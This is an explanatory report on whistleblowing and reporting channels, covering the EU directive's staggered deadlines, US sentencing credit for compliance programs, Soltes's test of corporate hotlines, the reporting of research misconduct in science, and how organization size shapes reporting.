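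The results also matter for how companies treat internal reports, because the threat of an outside report puts little pressure on a company if the authority is unlikely to act. The office's first 18 months would give a German company little reason to fear it, though an employee could still go straight to a prosecutor, a regulator or, in some circumstances, the press.

### Two tests of a mandate

Sarbanes-Oxley is a poor test of whether a legal requirement leads to more reporting. Most listed companies had to comply within the same year, so there are few similar companies to compare them with. Nobody collected good figures on hotline use beforehand. The act also introduced new rules on auditing and internal controls around the same time, so a change in detected fraud could have come from any of them. Dyck and colleagues' lawsuit study had too few cases from after the act to show an effect.

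Later differences among companies under the same mandate are more informative. The companies that Stubben and Welch studied were listed in the United States, so section 301 generally applied to them all, yet some used their hotlines far more than others. If the law determined how much employees reported, hotline use would have varied less. The mandate may still have raised reporting at every company, but how a company runs its channel also matters a great deal.

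The directive offers a better test because member states introduced the requirement at different times, and many gave smaller employers longer to comply. DLA Piper's guide lists the dates.

| Country | Employers with 250 or more workers | Employers with 50 to 249 workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | December 17, 2021 | December 17, 2023 | 24 months |
| Portugal | June 18, 2022 | June 18, 2022 | None |
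| Sweden | July 17, 2022 | December 17, 2023 | 17 months |
| Germany | July 2, 2023 | December 17, 2023 | 5½ months |
| Poland | September 25, 2024 | September 25, 2024 | None |

For two years, a Danish company with 260 workers needed a channel and one with 240 did not, although the two were probably similar in most other ways. Suppose tax inspectors audited random companies just above and just below the threshold and found serious violations at 10% of both groups in 2021. If the rate in 2023 was 7% among the larger companies and 9% among the smaller ones, then

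effect of the mandate = (7% − 10%) − (9% − 10%) = −2 percentage points

The larger companies improved by three points and the smaller ones, which were not subject to the requirement, improved by one, so the estimated effect of the mandate is two points. Because the law rather than the company determines who needs a channel, good management would not distort this comparison as it does the one between companies with many and few reports. Researchers could check the result in Portugal, where companies of both sizes had to comply on the same day, so the larger ones should not show this extra improvement.

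A study comparing companies just above and below the size threshold would need about 2,900 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 7% and 9%. Denmark probably has too few companies near the threshold, so the study would have to combine several countries. It would also need data on which companies had set up a channel. If only half of the larger companies complied and none of the smaller ones had a channel, a two-point average effect would mean a four-point effect at the companies with a channel.

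Some companies set up reporting channels before the law required them to. Rahmatdi (2023) found in *Corporate whistleblowing systems in the digital era* that companies' decisions to adopt web-based reporting platforms run by outside providers depended partly on what others in their country had done. A Danish company with 240 workers may therefore have copied its larger competitors early, which would make the mandate's effect look smaller than it was. Rahmatdi also reports that France, the Netherlands, Croatia, Latvia and Lithuania had required channels at many companies before the directive's deadline. These countries can still serve as a comparison, since little should change at their companies when the directive takes effect.

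Existing research has made little use of these dates. A study in Rahmatdi's dissertation suggests that whistleblowing systems affected what auditors charged the European companies that introduced them. Audit fees may reflect how risky an auditor thinks a client is, but they don't measure misconduct. Companies that chose to introduce a system may also have been changing in other ways.

The main obstacle is a lack of data. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), member states send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to public authorities, but these exclude reports made to companies. The European Economic and Social Committee has called for systematic publication of data on procedures, outcomes and follow-up. Slovenia goes further than the directive requires by making employers that must have an internal channel give the anti-corruption commission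 data, by March 1 each year, on the reports they received the year before. If other countries did the same, and included employers with no reports, researchers could see how many of the required channels receive any reports.

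## Sentencing credit for compliance programs and hotlines that exist only on paper

Sarbanes-Oxley requires listed companies to have a channel for accounting complaints. For most other corporate crime, US law instead offers a lower fine: since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have told judges to reduce the fine of a convicted organization that had an effective compliance program, which must include a reporting channel. Judges have almost never given this reduction. Prosecutors' decisions about whether to charge a company matter more, but prosecutors judge a program largely on evidence from the company. A company can produce plenty of documents about a hotline that doesn't work.

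### What the guidelines require

Under section 8B2.1, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2013), an organization must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime and promote a culture of ethical conduct and obedience to the law. The section also sets seven minimum requirements:

- written standards and procedures
- oversight by the board, with a senior executive in charge and someone who runs the program day to day and can go directly to the board
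- reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of misconduct out of positions of authority
- training for directors, managers and other staff
- monitoring, auditing and a reporting channel
- incentives for following the program and discipline for breaking its rules
- a reasonable response to any crime the organization discovers, including steps to prevent another

The organization has to publicize the channel, and staff must be able to use it to report crime and ask for guidance without fear of retaliation. The channel "may include mechanisms that allow for anonymity or confidentiality," so anonymity is optional, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley requires it for accounting complaints. Despite the reward, only 51% of Fortune 1000 companies had a hotline in 1994, three years after the guidelines took effect, according to a survey cited by Soltes.

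A program can count as effective even if it failed to prevent the crime in question. Otherwise no convicted organization could earn the credit.

### How the credit changes a fine

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2016), the judge first finds the base fine, which is the largest of the organization's gain, its victims' loss, and a figure from a table that ranks offenses by seriousness. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at five points. The organization gets up to five more if senior people took part in the crime or tolerated it, with more points for larger organizations. It also gets points for past offenses, violating a court order or obstructing justice. An effective compliance program takes off three points. Accepting responsibility takes off one point, or two if the organization also cooperates, or a total of five if it does both and reports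 the crime promptly.

Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier. Multiplying the base fine by each gives the range in which the guidelines advise the judge to set the fine. The table shows some of the scores.

| Culpability score | Multipliers | Range on a $10 million base fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 2.0 to 4.0 | $20 million to $40 million |
| 8 | 1.6 to 3.2 | $16 million to $32 million |
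| 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10 million to $20 million |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4 million to $8 million |
| 0 or less | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

Suppose a company's staff shredded documents on its behalf during the investigation. Obstruction adds three points, which brings the score to eight. Credit for an effective program would bring the score back to five and lower the fine range from $16–32 million to $10–20 million, saving the company $6 million at the bottom and $12 million at the top.

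Soltes notes that fines can fall by as much as 95%, but that requires a culpability score of zero or less. A company that starts at five points and earns only the three-point program credit still has two. The credit doesn't lower the fine range for a company with a score of 13, because all scores of ten or more have the same multipliers.

### What bars the credit

An organization loses the credit if it learned of the crime and unreasonably delayed telling the authorities. It generally also loses the credit if a senior executive took part in the crime, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. If the executive's organization has fewer than 200 employees, or if the person involved was instead a manager below the top level, the court presumes the program was ineffective, but the organization can try to prove otherwise.

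Since 2010 there has been an exception for cases that involve senior executives. The organization must meet four conditions:

- The people who run the compliance program report directly to the board or one of its committees.
- The program detected the crime before outsiders did or were likely to.
- The organization promptly reported the crime to the authorities.
- Nobody who runs the program was involved.

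A hotline can help a company meet the second condition, since an employee's report may be how the program detects the crime. The first condition would have excluded companies like Theranos, where complaints about the lab went to the executives responsible for it.

### Eleven organizations in thirty years

Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, reviewed the guidelines' first 30 years for the Sentencing Commission. Courts sentenced 4,946 organizations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, and 11 of them received credit for a compliance program. Many of the others could not have received it, because the fine rules exclude environmental and some other crimes, and courts can skip the calculation if an organization can't pay. But even among the 2,421 organizations to which courts applied the rules, only 0.5% received the credit.

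Courts still rarely give the credit. One of 45 organizations received it in fiscal 2023, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's yearly fact sheet, *Sentenced Organizations*. The Commission lists none among the 31 in 2024, and its *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* lists one among 36 in 2025. The three-year total is two of 112, or 1.8%, which is too few to show that courts have become more generous.

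Six of the original 11 companies had fewer than 50 employees. In seven, managers had been involved in the crime or tolerated it. None of the 11 had reported its crime to the authorities, so none should have qualified through the 2010 exception, which requires prompt reporting. The court documents contain few details about the companies' compliance programs, so they don't show other companies what sort of hotline a judge considers good enough.

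One reason for the low number is that 89.6% of the sentenced organizations had no compliance program. Another is that 58.3% of those sentenced under the fine rules got extra points because people in authority took part in the crime or tolerated it. Such involvement usually also rules out the credit or makes it much harder to get.

Grilli and colleagues suggest that lacking an effective program may contribute to prosecution. Their data can't establish this, because the data include no organizations that avoided prosecution. About 70% of the sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and businesses that small may seldom have a formal program whether or not they break the law. Programs have also become more common among sentenced organizations. Fiscal 2021 was the only year in which more than half had one (58%).

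### Why the charging decision matters more

A company can use the sentencing credit only after a conviction. Many companies avoid conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company meets certain conditions, or a non-prosecution agreement, in which they don't file charges. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's figures don't include either type of agreement. Since 1999 the Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider a company's compliance program when they decide whether to charge it.

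The stakes are also higher at this stage because a conviction can drive away customers as well as bring a fine. In the worked example, the sentencing credit is worth $6 million to $12 million, but if a convicted organization has a 0.5% chance of receiving it, the expected saving is only $30,000 to $60,000. An organization with a good program has a better chance of receiving the credit, but it is also more likely to avoid conviction.

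Large companies benefit most. Only 6.4% of the organizations sentenced over the 30 years had 1,000 or more employees. Public Citizen's *Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low* reports that these agreements tend to go to bigger companies, and that 15% of the agreements with large corporations involve repeat offenders. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants tougher enforcement, sees this as a failure of deterrence. It may be, although a company with 200,000 employees has many more chances to reoffend than one with 50.

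### How prosecutors judge a hotline

The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, as revised in September 2024, lists questions for prosecutors to ask. Several go beyond whether employees know about the hotline and use it:

- **Access.** Does the company have an anonymous channel and, if not, why not? Does it do anything that discourages reports?
- **Trust.** Does the company test whether employees feel comfortable using the hotline?
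- **Investigation.** Do compliance staff have full access to the reports, and does the company measure how quickly it responds?
- **Testing.** Does the company periodically follow a report from start to finish?
- **Retaliation.** Does the company have a policy against it, and does it teach employees about outside whistleblower programs as well as its own hotline?

These questions are sensible and cover most of the reporting chain. But Soltes points out that prosecutors have typically relied on the company for evidence that its program works, and only after charging it. He argues that companies should get credit for programs that were effective at the time of the misconduct, as the sentencing guidelines provide, and not for changes made afterward.

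Prosecutors also rely on companies' own accounts after a case is settled. The Justice Department's Fraud Section was overseeing the compliance programs of 39 companies, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section’s 2025 Year in Review*. Six had an independent monitor, and the other 33 reported on themselves. The department narrowed its use of monitors in May 2025, according to WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review*, so self-reporting is likely to remain the norm.

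### The cosmetic compliance argument

Critics think this system encourages companies to spend money on whatever regulators can see, whether or not it works. In a 2003 article, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec called the result "cosmetic compliance." She noted that many areas of US law reduce a company's liability if it has a compliance program. Courts and regulators can't easily observe whether a program prevents misconduct, but they can see a code of conduct, training records and a hotline number. She argued that if they accept these, companies pay smaller penalties without behaving any better, and the law deters less misconduct than it would if it ignored compliance programs altogether.

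William Laufer, who studies corporate crime, compares compliance programs to insurance. People with insurance sometimes take less care because someone else will bear the loss. Similarly, a company with enough compliance measures can blame a crime on a rogue employee who ignored the training, so its executives have less reason to prevent further crimes.

If written policies alone were enough to fool judges, more than 11 organizations would have received the credit. The argument is more plausible for charging decisions, where the reward is larger and prosecutors negotiate with companies in private. Researchers can test it, because if companies buy hotlines mainly for show, many of the hotlines should fail when somebody tries to use them.

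### Four questions for 250 companies

Soltes ran that test in 2017 on a random sample of 250 companies, drawn from 685 large and mid-sized US companies in two stock indexes. The figures below come from his 2018 draft. The Journal of Accounting Research published the final version in 2020.

He wrote four messages with advice from compliance officers, who told him that his first versions were too well written to pass for real reports. Each asked for guidance about a possible problem:

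- **Bribery.** A city council member wants to use the company's parking lot for an event at his child's school. The council decides on zoning, and a colleague suggests having someone else at the school make the request officially. Is this all right?
- **False accounts.** A supervisor says to hold off paying some invoices until next quarter to balance the budget. Should the employee do it?
- **Harassment.** A photo shows a coworker at a white-supremacist rally with a swastika sign. Does this violate company policy?
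- **Discrimination.** A manager assigns staff to a client partly on the basis of who enjoys drinking with the client. What should an employee do who doesn't drink for religious reasons?

Soltes sent the messages in random order over two months, through web forms where he could and by email otherwise. He had also planned to report by phone, but the people who took his calls wrote down such different versions that companies would not have received the same report. So for phone lines he only checked whether someone would take an anonymous report. He checked for a reply about two weeks after sending each message.

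### What got in the way

Soltes found at least one obstacle to reporting at 49 companies, which was 20% of the total and 21% of those he could test. He couldn't test another 19, mostly because only staff could see the contact details. One email hotline for anonymous reports accepted messages only from company email accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an anonymous report.

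Most of the 53 obstacles Soltes recorded were less serious. Twenty were links to a hotline vendor's general website, where a reporter would not find the company's own form. Another 13 were web forms that didn't work properly, for example because they required a location but didn't list the right one. Soltes classed only 16 obstacles as serious enough to break a channel, such as disconnected phone lines and email addresses that bounced. Those 16 affected at most 7% of the companies he could test, and some of the affected companies also had a second channel that worked.

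In their codes of conduct, 33 companies (13%) discouraged anonymous reports, typically by encouraging people to give their names. These companies were more likely to have characteristics that predict weak financial controls, and they tended to have had more regulatory violations in recent years. The estimated probability of discouraging anonymity was 10% for a company with one violation and 17% for a company with three. A company may want names because they make investigations easier, but discouraging anonymity is likely to put off nervous reporters, and it was more common at companies with more problems to find.

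Obstacles, by contrast, were more common at companies whose characteristics predict strong controls. Soltes suggests that these companies may get fewer reports and so fail to notice a broken link. That looks more like neglect than deliberate obstruction, and it fits his guess that many hotlines worked when they were new and then deteriorated. Companies with a recent criminal conviction were also somewhat more likely to have an obstacle, even though a conviction often leads to a review of the compliance program. But only about ten companies in the sample had a recent conviction, and the association disappeared when he counted only broken channels.

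### What the companies replied

Companies answered about 90% of the messages within two weeks, on average in less than five days. For the other 64 of 638 messages, the company either didn't reply in that time or closed the case without replying. Soltes sent each distinct message to between 152 and 164 companies, well short of 250, because some had no web or email channel he could use. The 90% therefore covers only companies whose channels let a message through.

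Together, the two results give a rough estimate of how often someone who tries a large company's hotline gets an answer. The share would be 71% (79% × 90%) if every obstacle stopped the reporter, and 84% (93% × 90%) if only the serious ones did.

Companies were about as likely to answer the questions about money as those about harassment and discrimination. Most asked for more information, which is reasonable because the messages were vague. Those that answered directly gave inconsistent advice. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer about the parking lot, 52% said yes, and the rest said no or close to it. One cited its anti-bribery policy, while another described it as a way to be a good neighbor. On the delayed invoices, one company warned of "a form of financial fraud" and another said the delay was simply a way to manage cash flow. Two referred the employee to human resources.

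Soltes also estimates that a company had an 18% chance of calling the invoice problem serious if a named person signed the reply and a 4% chance if nobody did. People who sign may feel more responsible for their advice, or companies may have assigned a named person to cases they already considered serious.

### What the test settles

The results contradict the view that many companies set up hotlines for legal cover and never follow up. Companies sent an average of 143 words to an anonymous stranger, which they would have little reason to do if they wanted only a phone number to show a prosecutor. Still, one company in five had an obstacle, which is far from rare, even though the sample supports the hotline vendor NAVEX Global's 2017 response to critical press coverage, which said that neglect and misuse of hotlines are not the norm among large organizations. Smaller listed companies, which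 Soltes left out, may well do worse because fewer have compliance staff.

Soltes's test shows whether a report can get in and whether someone responds. A polite reply doesn't show that a company would investigate an executive, because none of the four messages named anybody, accused a senior manager or gave enough detail for a full investigation, and Soltes didn't answer the companies' follow-up questions. The test also doesn't show whether the person who responds is independent of the wrongdoer, what the investigation finds or what the company does next. It couldn't detect retaliation either, because the reporter didn't work at the companies. Wells Fargo might have passed, since its ethics line took calls about sales abuses for years.

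The cosmetic compliance argument therefore remains plausible only in a narrower form. Most large companies have a hotline that answers, so few of their hotlines exist only on paper. But a company could still handle minor complaints efficiently while protecting its top executives from serious ones, and this test would not detect that.

Soltes proposes that the FBI call a company's hotline before prosecutors decide on charges. The call would cost little, but a company that knows it is under investigation has time to fix its hotline. Calling randomly chosen companies would better test whether hotlines work when companies don't expect a check. Neither regulators nor auditors had routinely made such checks.

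### The ethics of test reports

Test reports take investigators' time and involve some deception. Harvard's ethics board decided that Soltes's study wasn't research on human subjects, because he was writing to companies rather than people. The university's lawyers worried more about fraudulent misrepresentation, so he asked questions instead of making accusations and agreed not to name the companies. If a form required him to say whether he was an employee, he chose the default answer but added that he didn't want to give his actual position.

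Soltes designed the messages to make an expensive investigation unlikely, but one company answered the invoice question by saying it had hired an outside forensics expert. The companies never learned they had taken part, according to Compliance Week's *When academic studies and hoax hotline claims go ‘off the rails’* (2021).

A later study caused much more trouble. In June 2021 a doctoral student at the National University of Singapore sent companies fabricated allegations, including one that a senior employee had admitted to insider trading. A NAVEX executive estimated that 200 to 300 companies received them. The student thought the claims were too vague to prompt an investigation, but a vague claim of serious misconduct can lead a company to investigate more widely. Compliance Week reports that such an investigation can cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that a single call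 to an outside lawyer can cost about $1,000. If 250 companies each made one call, they would spend about $250,000. The university ended the study and said it would not use the data.

Soltes defends his own work by distinguishing an inquiry from a false allegation against identifiable people, which can harm an innocent person as well as waste money. But relying on inquiries limits what his method can reveal, because a company's answer to a question about a parking lot doesn't show how it would treat an accusation against its chief executive.

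A company's independent directors could run a more demanding test with fewer ethical problems. They could consent on the company's behalf, have an outsider submit a realistic report about a fictitious senior manager, and stop the test before it harmed anyone or became expensive. Unlike Soltes, they could read the case file to see who received the report, whether that person tried to identify the sender, and whether anyone began to investigate.

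## Reporting research misconduct in science

American scientists report suspected misconduct about as often as employees in companies do, but few of their reports lead to an investigation known outside the university. Researchers with federal funding said in a survey that officials had heard about 58% of suspected incidents. For every 56 incidents that officials heard about, the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees these cases, received roughly one investigation report.

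Science is a useful comparison because research groups have features that most workplaces in the hotline data lack. A lab may have only ten members, and nobody else may know exactly how an experiment went. A doctoral student relies on one supervisor for funding, data and letters of recommendation. People in the lab often believe strongly in the work, so an accusation can feel like an attack on it. Outsiders also struggle to judge these disputes, because a supervisor who discards an odd measurement may be committing fraud or using good judgment. It is fairly simple, by comparison, for a clerk to make a case about an invoice for goods that never arrived.

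### How US universities handle an allegation

Federal rules cover institutions that apply for or receive research money from the Public Health Service, a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication means making up data, and falsification means manipulating equipment or changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. To find someone responsible, an institution must show that the person more likely than not committed the act, that they did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the act departed significantly from accepted practice.

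The government published a revision of these rules on September 17, 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It took effect on January 1, 2025, but institutions must follow it only for allegations they receive on or after January 1, 2026. They had until April 30, 2026 to send ORI their new policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*.

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit | What ORI receives |
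|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment: is the allegation credible, specific and within the rules? | The institution's research integrity officer or another official | None, but it must be prompt | No report if the case ends here, though the institution must keep a file |
| Inquiry: does the early evidence justify an investigation? | The same official or a committee | 90 days, or longer with reasons | A report within 30 days if the answer is yes; otherwise the institution keeps a file |
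| Investigation: did misconduct occur, and who did it? | A senior official of the institution, after an investigation report | 180 days, unless ORI extends it | The full record |
| Federal review: was the institution's work sound? | ORI | None | |

The institution therefore investigates itself. ORI can respond to an allegation at any time, but under the Code of Federal Regulations, if it decides that one deserves an inquiry, it forwards the case to the institution or to another part of the health department. The integrity officer and the official who makes the final decision must be different people, but both act for the institution. A university has reasons to prefer finding nothing. The government may try to recover the grant money, and the case may embarrass a well-known professor. The government's estimates also imply that the paperwork alone takes an institution about 960 hours and costs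 $106,000.

Institutions also face pressure to investigate properly. ORI checks whether the institution was thorough and objective, and can send the case back, make its own finding or have the health department take over. It can also revoke the institution's research integrity assurance, without which the agencies can't release funds. Few corporate investigations get this much outside scrutiny. The rules also make it harder for the accused to interfere, as an executive did at Wirecard. Whenever possible, the institution must secure the research records by the time it tells the accused about the allegation. If the accused then deliberately destroys records, that counts as evidence of misconduct.

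Most of this scrutiny applies only to cases that reach an investigation. ORI may ask for the file on a case that ended earlier, but the institution doesn't have to send it otherwise. The institution also doesn't have to tell the person who made the allegation how the inquiry ended. The final rule omits the government's earlier proposals to let ORI publish notices of institutional actions that ended without a finding or settlement and to have ORI intervene earlier in some cases, according to Hinckley Allen's *ORI Issues Final Revisions to 2005 PHS Research Misconduct Regulations*.

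### The gap between what researchers see and what ORI hears

ORI commissioned a survey in 2006 to find out whether its small caseload reflected the actual amount of misconduct. *Repairing research integrity* (Titus, Wells and Rhoades, 2008) reports that 8.7% of the NIH-funded scientists who responded had seen or had direct evidence of suspected misconduct in their own department between 2002 and 2005. *Survey* (Fisher, 2008) gives the sample as 2,212 scientists at 605 institutions. Respondents described 201 incidents. Someone had reported 58% of these to officials, while 37% had gone unreported.

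These figures are shares of incidents, whereas the corporate surveys give the share of witnesses who reported. Respondents may not have known that a colleague had reported the incident, so the true share could be higher than 58%.

*US research fraud poll sparks alarm* (Gill, 2008) gives an extrapolated estimate of 2,325 possible misconduct cases a year among all NIH-funded researchers, of which 1,350 were reported. In the same period, ORI received an average of 24 investigation reports a year. Some of the gap may come from double counting, since several people in a department can see the same incident. If three researchers saw each one, there would be only 775 incidents a year, about 450 of them reported, but that would still be almost 19 reported incidents for every investigation report ORI received.

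The missing cases must have ended between the first report and a formal investigation. Universities may have correctly judged that many of them were mistakes or were not covered by the rules. Department heads may have settled others informally or covered them up. The survey can't show how often each happened, but ORI could find out for recent cases by reviewing a random sample of the files that institutions now have to keep on allegations they closed early.

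### How common misconduct is, and what the definition leaves out

Surveys that ask scientists about their own conduct suggest that fabrication and falsification are uncommon but not rare. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined seven surveys and found that 1.97% of scientists admitted they had fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). *Negativland*, an article on publishing in psychology, reports a figure of 14.12% for falsification when surveys asked about colleagues instead.

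Fanelli's 14% is the share of respondents who recalled at least one incident of a colleague falsifying data, not the share of scientists who falsify data. Most people have several colleagues. If 1.97% of scientists have falsified data and a respondent knows the work of eight others, the chance that at least one of the eight has done so is about 15%. The 14% and 1.97% figures are therefore compatible, although people probably do hide some of their own misconduct.

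The surveys in Fanelli's review are also old and mostly American. *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* points out that 15 of the 21 came from the United States and that the newest data were from 2005. A more recent Dutch survey of 6,813 researchers, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, found higher rates. An estimated 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years, and 4.2% had falsified it. The survey used randomized response. In one version of this method, respondents roll a die, and anyone who rolls a six answers yes whatever the truth is. Nobody can tell which yes answers are confessions, but researchers can estimate how many are by subtracting the expected number of forced ones. This protection may explain some of the difference from the earlier surveys.

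The Dutch survey also found that researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct had 38% lower odds of committing it. Fear of detection may deter them, or researchers who do careful work may have more faith in reviewers.

Most questionable research conduct falls outside the federal definition of misconduct, whereas a corporate hotline accepts reports of almost anything. About half of the Dutch researchers frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices other than fabrication and falsification. In a survey of more than 2,000 American psychologists that *Negativland* cites, 67% had selectively reported studies that "worked." The federal rules also exclude honest error, differences of opinion, self-plagiarism and authorship disputes, and leave retaliation and the misuse of money to other laws.

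A narrow definition makes allegations easier to check, because an investigator can compare a published figure with the lab's records and often get a clear answer. But a student whose supervisor bullies people or publishes only the favorable experiments may find that the best-developed reporting process in science doesn't cover the problem.

### What happens to the people who report

The main evidence on outcomes is a survey of 68 whistleblowers from closed federal cases, which the Research Triangle Institute completed for the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) in 1995. According to the *ORI Annual Report 1995* (1996), 69% experienced at least one negative consequence and 25% a serious one, such as losing their position or being denied tenure or a raise. The Los Angeles Times' *A Question of Integrity* adds that two in five were pressured to drop the allegation or faced countercharges of misconduct,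 and that colleagues ostracized one in four. The Online Ethics Center's *Topics* puts the share with significant consequences at only about 10%, but it may be using a stricter definition, since its examples are losing a job or research support.

The 69% is well above the 46% who reported retaliation in the two large corporate surveys, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, the science survey counted any negative consequence, including a slow manuscript review, and covered only people whose cases had reached the federal government. Raising a concern privately with a department head is probably less risky.

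Whistleblowers suffered these consequences whether or not investigators upheld their allegations. They most often blamed the most serious consequences on officials at the institution, which must protect people who report misconduct.

Even so, about 62% thought that reporting had a neutral effect overall on their careers and lives. When asked whether they would report again, 68% said they would and another 12% said they probably would. Their willingness is not a good guide to how willing other scientists are to report, because everyone in the survey had already chosen to do so once.

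The accused can suffer too. According to a later survey for the Office of Research Integrity, about 70% of the closed cases in the office's files ended without a finding of misconduct. Of the 54 exonerated scientists who responded, 39% said the allegation had hurt their careers, the Los Angeles Times reports. A process that protected only the person reporting would seriously harm some scientists who are later cleared.

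ORI wanted to build on the whistleblower survey, but by then it interpreted its confidentiality rules so strictly that it couldn't give researchers a list of names. Greene, Bonito and colleagues (2011) instead interviewed 102 research integrity officers for *Whistleblowers in Research Misconduct Cases*. Of the 77 officers who had dealt with someone who made an allegation, 71% said the most recent one was a professor or held a similarly senior post, while 23% said it was a student, technician, postdoctoral researcher or other junior person. Another 11 officers had met only people who considered making an allegation and decided against it, and six of them said the most recent was junior. Junior researchers seem less likely to go through with a report, but 11 officers are too few to be sure.

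This may be partly because they can't easily ask for advice without starting a case. Nearly all the officers told people they would have to act on any substantial information about misconduct, and more than two-thirds did not suggest describing the problem hypothetically. Anonymity also seems to play a smaller role than in companies. Only 8% of the most recent allegations came from someone who withheld their name at first, compared with 55% of reports at the median organization in NAVEX's data. In a lab of ten people, the details of a report would often identify the person who made it.

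### Six students and their supervisor

In 2005, graduate students of Elizabeth Goodwin, a geneticist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found what looked like falsified data in one of her grant applications. They reported her to the university, which investigated, and she resigned early the next year. In 2010 she pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

The reporting process succeeded in this case, but Jennifer Couzin's 2006 article in *Science* describes the consequences for the six students in the lab. Three gave up their doctorates after spending a combined 16 years on them. Two others started again, one of them at another university.

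Most of this harm happened because the university believed the students, not because anyone retaliated against them. They lost their supervisor, their projects and years of work, and a ban on retaliation doesn't help a student whose lab closes. A university could reduce this harm by promising, before anybody reports misconduct, to pay for the extra years and find each student a new supervisor.

Compensation may come too late to help a whistleblower. The Scientist's *Veteran whistleblowers advise other would-be ethical resisters to carefully weigh personal consequences* describes Carolyn Phinney, a researcher who won $1.246 million in court but was left unemployed and with post-traumatic stress disorder. Well-known cases like hers are a poor guide to the usual outcome.

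### Readers outside the lab

Readers of scientific papers can also find misconduct without anybody in the lab speaking up. A reader who notices that a paper uses the same image for two different experiments can write to the journal or the university. Under the federal rules, anyone can make an allegation by any means of communication, as long as it goes directly to an official of the institution or the health department. A comment on a website therefore isn't an allegation until somebody reports it to an official.

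Journals retracted four studies of the neural tube, the part of an embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord, after an investigation by the University of Maryland, according to The Transmitter's *University probe leads to retraction of four neural tube studies* (2026). The problems included duplicated images, which anyone can spot by comparing the images in a published paper, without knowing the people involved or how they ran the experiment.

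An outside reader usually doesn't depend on the accused for a job, but may still suffer for reporting misconduct. In *Science whistleblowers need better support*, Sanders describes the legal action that followed his efforts to correct published papers. He found it most damaging that others discouraged this work and didn't value it. He wants universities to give such critics financial and moral support.

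Readers can usually show that something is wrong with a paper but not why. The historian Nicholas Steneck told the Los Angeles Times that an unofficial check of about 150 randomly chosen papers had found technical errors in at least half, and that nobody knew how many were honest mistakes. Establishing intent generally requires the original data and interviews, so the case goes back to the institution. Readers are also unlikely to notice invented numbers that look plausible.

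Readers can check only what scientists publish. Goodwin's students found the suspicious data in a grant application, which readers of her papers would not have seen. Companies, including AI labs, keep much more of their work private, so they depend more on insiders to report problems.

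## How size, secrecy and shared mission change reporting

Most hotline data come from large companies, so they may be a poor guide to organizations that are small, secretive, devoted to a cause or under one founder's control. Small size and secrecy reduce the number of people who can report a problem and make an anonymous reporter easier to identify. Belief in a shared mission can either discourage people from speaking up or motivate them to do it. Stock options and founder control probably discourage reporting, but the evidence for both is indirect.

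### Small organizations

In ACFE's 2026 fraud survey, 24% of victim organizations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones. No other anti-fraud measure in the survey had a wider gap. Only 26% of the small organizations had an independent audit committee, against 81% of the larger ones, so many of their employees had neither a hotline nor an independent director to tell. The survey covers only organizations that had suffered a fraud an examiner investigated, so these figures may not hold for small organizations in general.

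A small organization may also need a hotline less, because employees can speak to the owner directly, though that doesn't help if the owner is committing the fraud. Across organizations of all sizes, examiners named the lack of a reporting mechanism as the primary weakness behind fewer than 1% of frauds.

Small companies with a channel often receive no reports through it. In ASIC's survey, 57% of companies with fewer than 1,000 employees had no reports in the year, compared with 4% of those with 5,000 or more. Much of this difference comes from headcount alone. At the survey's median of 0.22 reports per 100 employees, a company with 300 employees would receive none in about half of all years. Its directors can therefore learn very little from a year without reports, and would have to send in a test report to find out whether the line works.

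Employees of smaller companies also filed fewer reports per head. Among companies with a dedicated reporting webpage, the median was 0.15 reports per 100 employees in the smallest size group and 0.45 in the largest. NAVEX's data show the opposite pattern, probably because they exclude companies with fewer than 10 reports.

Anonymity protects a reporter only if many people could have written the report. Suppose a report mentions a remark from a meeting and a figure from a restricted spreadsheet. In a company of 5,000 employees, 12 attended the meeting and 40 can open the spreadsheet, but only three people are in both groups. If one of the three is the accused, there are two suspects left. In a small organization, such as a university lab, almost any detail leaves this few suspects. The accused may also retaliate without being certain and punish the wrong person. Investigators can reduce the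 risk by keeping the report's wording from the accused and looking for the same facts in a routine audit.

### When several people know

A small team also has fewer potential reporters. If each witness independently has a 30% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of *n* witnesses reports is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. That is 51% for two witnesses and 97% for ten.

Witnesses are rarely independent, partly because they often share a boss. Each may also assume that someone else will report, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The table compares independent witnesses with an invented example of each problem.

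| Witnesses | Independent, 30% each | Shared conditions: 60% each in half of workplaces, 0% in the rest | Diffusion: 30% for a lone witness, 10% each if others know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 19% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 41% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 65% |

Shared conditions make additional witnesses less useful, but diffusion can make two witnesses worse than one.

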